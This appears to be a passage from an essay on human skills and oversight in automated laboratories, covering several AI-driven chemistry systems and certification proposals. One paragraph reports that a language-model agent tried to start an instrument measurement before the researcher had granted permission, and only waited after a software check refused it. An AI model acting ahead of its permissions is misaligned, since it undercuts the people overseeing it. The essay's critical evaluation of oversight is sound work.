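The team found a record-performing catalyst for making propylene in five weeks, compared with an estimated 60 weeks of conventional experimentation. Huerta and colleagues, who include a member of the team, credit the scientists' input rather than automation alone. But the 60-week estimate is for work without the robots, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the scientists' edits to the model from the effect of the robots. Separating them would require running the same robots with a model that nobody could edit.

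Chang, Amsler and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning*, gave scientists a different kind of control. Their system, SARA-H, looks for ways to make particular crystal phases in thin films of metal oxides. A laser heats a narrow stripe of film for an instant, with the centre hotter than the edges, so each stripe shows the effects of a range of temperatures. An X-ray beam then scans across the stripe. Software identifies the phases, updates a map of the conditions that produce each one, and chooses the next stripe.

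A scientist first lists the phases that might be worth making, and the software tries to maximise each in turn. During the run, the scientist watches the results and can add or drop phases. For example, a scientist might drop a phase if the conditions for making it are already mapped well enough, or if it seems impossible to stabilise. Scientists could also narrow the search or correct a misread X-ray pattern. In a campaign on oxides of bismuth and titanium, the team used this control to map the conditions for making a bismuth-containing form of titanium dioxide, which theory predicts will be a better catalyst under light.

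Chang and colleagues tested their search strategies in simulation, running most of them 500 times on a map based on real measurements. They scored each strategy by how far its best sample fell short of the best possible one, and concluded that human input can make the search significantly more efficient.

Both projects measured results but not anyone's skill, which might also benefit. A scientist who has to decide whether to drop a phase must follow the run, and so would know more about its current state if something went wrong. The decision also uses knowledge of the material, and Bainbridge thought people keep such knowledge only by using it. But neither arrangement gives practice in handling samples or repairing instruments. To flatten a bump, the chemist must also already know that it is wrong, so a student might learn little from the same screen.

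People learn from decisions when they find out how those decisions turned out, but supervisors can learn little from a single campaign about whether an edit helped, because nobody knows what the unedited model would have found. A laboratory could use one experiment in ten to test the unedited model's choice and compare the results. It would be even easier to have supervisors write down the yield they expect before each result appears, which takes seconds. After a few months, the laboratory could check from these records whether their judgement was improving. The programming experiment supports having people do this reasoning themselves, since the participants who fixed their own errors scored far better than those who let the chatbot write their code.

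Involving people more does not always help. Bainbridge described a study in which a system performed worse with computer assistance because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work. Chang and colleagues note that humans struggle to picture relationships among many variables but are good at interpreting results with physical intuition. A scientist can use that intuition to drop a hopeless phase, but second-guessing each recipe in a twelve-ingredient search probably just slows the search down.

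### Software that handles its own faults

Some researchers are instead trying to reduce the need for people to step in. In November 2026, a University of Toronto group reported in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* that it had tested an agent, based on the language model Claude Opus 5, that ran measurements on a real instrument. Chemists prepared 28 small wells, of which 24 tested six oxidants at four strengths each and four were controls. The aim was to find which well had produced the most of an orange-red type of dye. The researcher approved the goal, the method, the permitted wells and a limit on the number of measurements. The agent could then choose what to measure and interpret the results, but separate software checked each request before it reached the instrument.

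In the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, 8 hours and 27 minutes, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. It identified the best oxidant, and three chemists agreed with its identification of the product. The agent reported the amount as an upper bound where an impurity overlapped with the product.

The checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, all within the first 52 minutes. Most were routine, such as a repeated request or a well already in the queue. One was more important because the agent had tried to start a measurement before the researcher switched on its permission to do so. After the refusal, it posted a request and waited. The agent deferred to a person when the software made it, which is weaker evidence that it would recognise when it needed help than if it had asked before being stopped.

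The agent was better at finding faults than at repairing them. It flagged two wells as possible failed transfers, and neither gave usable data. It measured one again without success. When the researcher later asked it to measure both again, someone was using the instrument directly, and the system refused the request.

The human controls had gaps too. During the campaign, nobody tested the emergency stop or whether a warning sign would pause the run until a person reviewed it. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the database and bypassed the approval step.

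Because the agent had measured every well, the group replayed the stored data to see how it would choose wells with a limited number of measurements. It typically reached the best well at about the seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order, and identified the best well in every replay that allowed at least eight measurements. The group acknowledges that random order is an easy standard to beat. When the limit allowed all 28 wells, the agent worked through the plate and reached the best one at the 21st measurement, so the limit a person sets also affects how the agent searches.

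Unlike the Toronto agent, the robots tested in *Labference*, published the same month, have to pick things up. They work in a simulated laboratory and have to respond to what actually happened. For example, two tubes of equal mass have to sit opposite each other in a centrifuge, so if the first lands in slot 2 instead of slot 1, the second has to go in slot 8 instead of slot 7.

The first published results are for a simpler task. A sample sits on a balance, and the robot has to add one of four weights (10, 20, 50 or 100 grams) to bring the reading up to a target. Two of the systems tested, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.5, are robot-control models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. The researchers trained each on 180 demonstrations. In the third system, a GPT model directed the robot.

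| System | Trials | Chose the right weight | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50 | 20% | 16% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 50 | 18% | 8% |
| GPT-driven control | 10 | 100% | 80% |

Picking one of the four weights at random would be right 25% of the time, so the two trained models had learned to move weights without learning which one to move. When the balance read 170 grams and the target was 180, one model added the 100-gram weight and the other the 50-gram weight. The GPT-driven system always chose correctly but sometimes dropped the weight and tried to pick it up again. The researchers have not yet counted how often those attempts succeeded, which is the most important measure of recovery. With only ten trials, the system's true completion rate could be from about 44% to 97%.

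The GPT model also needed about 30 minutes of computing for some 50 seconds of movement. The simulation paused during the computing, but a real reaction would continue. A reactive intermediate with a ten-minute half-life would fall to an eighth of its original amount before the robot moved. Faster models would shorten this delay, so it is probably a less lasting obstacle than the dropped weights.

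### Will people still need to take over?

Neither system can yet replace the student on call, but both are early versions of a technology that is improving quickly. Scientific American reports that Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, compares automation in his laboratory to Waymo's driverless cars about five years ago. Huerta and colleagues expect agents to run the whole loop soon, while scientists edit the model's assumptions, interpret patterns and steer the campaign. If they are right, training people to rescue experiments could be a waste of time.

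The argument is stronger than it was in 1983, because software can be trained on records from many laboratories. The rare fault in the earlier calculation occurs once every 1,000 days in a laboratory with four supervisors, so each supervisor deals with it once every 4,000 days. If 1,000 similar laboratories pooled their records, the software would have about one new example a day to learn from. No person could get that much practice, and a supervisor who last dealt with the fault ten years ago might do more harm than the software would.

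Bainbridge's argument implies that each improvement in automation leaves people with fewer but harder faults. The remaining faults will be too rare or strange for the pooled records to cover, or they will mislead the sensors that the software relies on. The people who have to deal with them will be badly out of practice.

Even if all of that is true, automating recovery could still be worthwhile. Suppose a laboratory has 100 faults a year and its staff resolve 90 of them. New software then resolves 90, and the staff, now out of practice, resolve only half of the other 10. Five faults remain unresolved instead of 10, so the laboratory is better off even though its staff have become much worse at resolving faults.

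More generally, let *a* be the share of faults that the software resolves. Let *s* be the share that people resolved before it arrived and *s*′ the share they resolve of what it leaves them. If an unresolved fault costs *c* on average before and *c*′ afterwards, the software makes matters worse only when

(1 − *a*)(1 − *s*′)*c*′ > (1 − *s*)*c*.

In this example, each remaining fault would have to cause more than twice as much loss as an unresolved fault used to. That is possible, since a jammed rack might waste a night's work, whereas a hidden dispenser fault can spoil 15 days of data. Faults that the software wrongly marks as fixed also count as unresolved, and they may cause the greatest losses.

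Laboratories could therefore partly settle the disagreement by collecting data. They would need to record every fault, who or what dealt with it, whether the repair held and how much work was lost. If total losses keep falling through several generations of software while supervisors get no special practice, human take-over skills are becoming unnecessary in that kind of laboratory. If people step in less often but total losses grow, the reply is right.

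Researchers could get an answer sooner by staging faults that are new to both the software and the people, then comparing how the software alone, the people alone and the two together handle them. Some of the faults should corrupt a sensor, because the software that runs the lab's experiments and the software that checks them might then fail together.

Bainbridge expected people to stay involved for reasons other than efficiency, for example because some tasks would cost more to automate than the automation is worth. A laboratory might never buy a robot that can replace a seized motor if that happens only once in three years. Technicians would then still have work, but scientists wouldn't necessarily need to know how to finish the experiment by hand.

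### Training, certificates and reviewers

*Safe-SDL* argues that training and certification for operators "require development". Operators should understand what the system can and cannot do, recognise when to intervene, and keep the skills to run equipment by hand when the automation fails. The paper lists this as an open research problem and doesn't propose a syllabus or a test.

Its rules for the machines are more specific. A laboratory would gain more autonomy after completing, typically, hundreds of operations without an incident. After an incident, it would automatically drop to a lower level until someone had found and fixed the cause. However, if a system completes *n* operations without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 300 such operations, this upper limit is 1%, or an average of one incident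 a day in a laboratory that performs 100 operations a day.

Lowering the machine's level of autonomy also returns work to people just after the machine has gone wrong, and possibly after months with little to do. A laboratory that follows these rules would need staff who are still qualified to work at the lower level. It could require supervisors to pass a manual test before the machine gains autonomy, and to retake it periodically for as long as the machine keeps that autonomy.

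Some training exists or is planned. Canty and colleagues propose short "micro-certifications" and online courses for the technicians who will maintain, repair and restock these laboratories. They also argue that remote users, who may have only computational training, will need to practise overseeing an experiment. The University of Toronto's Acceleration Consortium advertises hands-on courses in the principles and tools of accelerated discovery in *Our plans for a materially better future*. The description doesn't mention a test of manual competence, and "hands-on" could mean only building and programming a small robot.

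In a fairly simple test of manual competence, a candidate could finish a half-completed synthesis with the software switched off, then find the mistake in the software's earlier analysis of an X-ray pattern. Retesting some candidates four months later would show how long the skills last, which no laboratory seems to have measured.

Da Silva and colleagues propose measures meant to protect research conclusions rather than scientists' skills. They want laboratories to pre-register important AI-driven projects, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, by stating the model's design, its training data and the validation protocol in advance. Because an optimiser updates its choice of experiments after every result, a laboratory could register only the rules for choosing and judging experiments, not a list of them.

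In the A-Lab case, pre-registering a rule could have settled whether a disordered version of a target counted as a success. Listing the training data might also have exposed the compound that the builders later had to remove because it was already in that data.

Da Silva and colleagues also want journals to recruit reviewers with the right expertise and to use checklists that make authors disclose a model's limitations, biases in its training data and all of its code. The checklists would not have made the A-Lab's builders compare their X-ray patterns with known compounds, the check that mattered most. A reviewer would have needed to know diffraction to ask for that comparison, so the proposal depends on reviewers having skills that automation may erode.

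Finally, they suggest that funders could require applicants to explain how their projects include human oversight. Like their other proposals, this one is untested. An applicant could also satisfy it with a paragraph about keeping humans in the loop. A funder could get a more useful answer by asking who in the laboratory can carry out the experiment without the software, and when they last did so.
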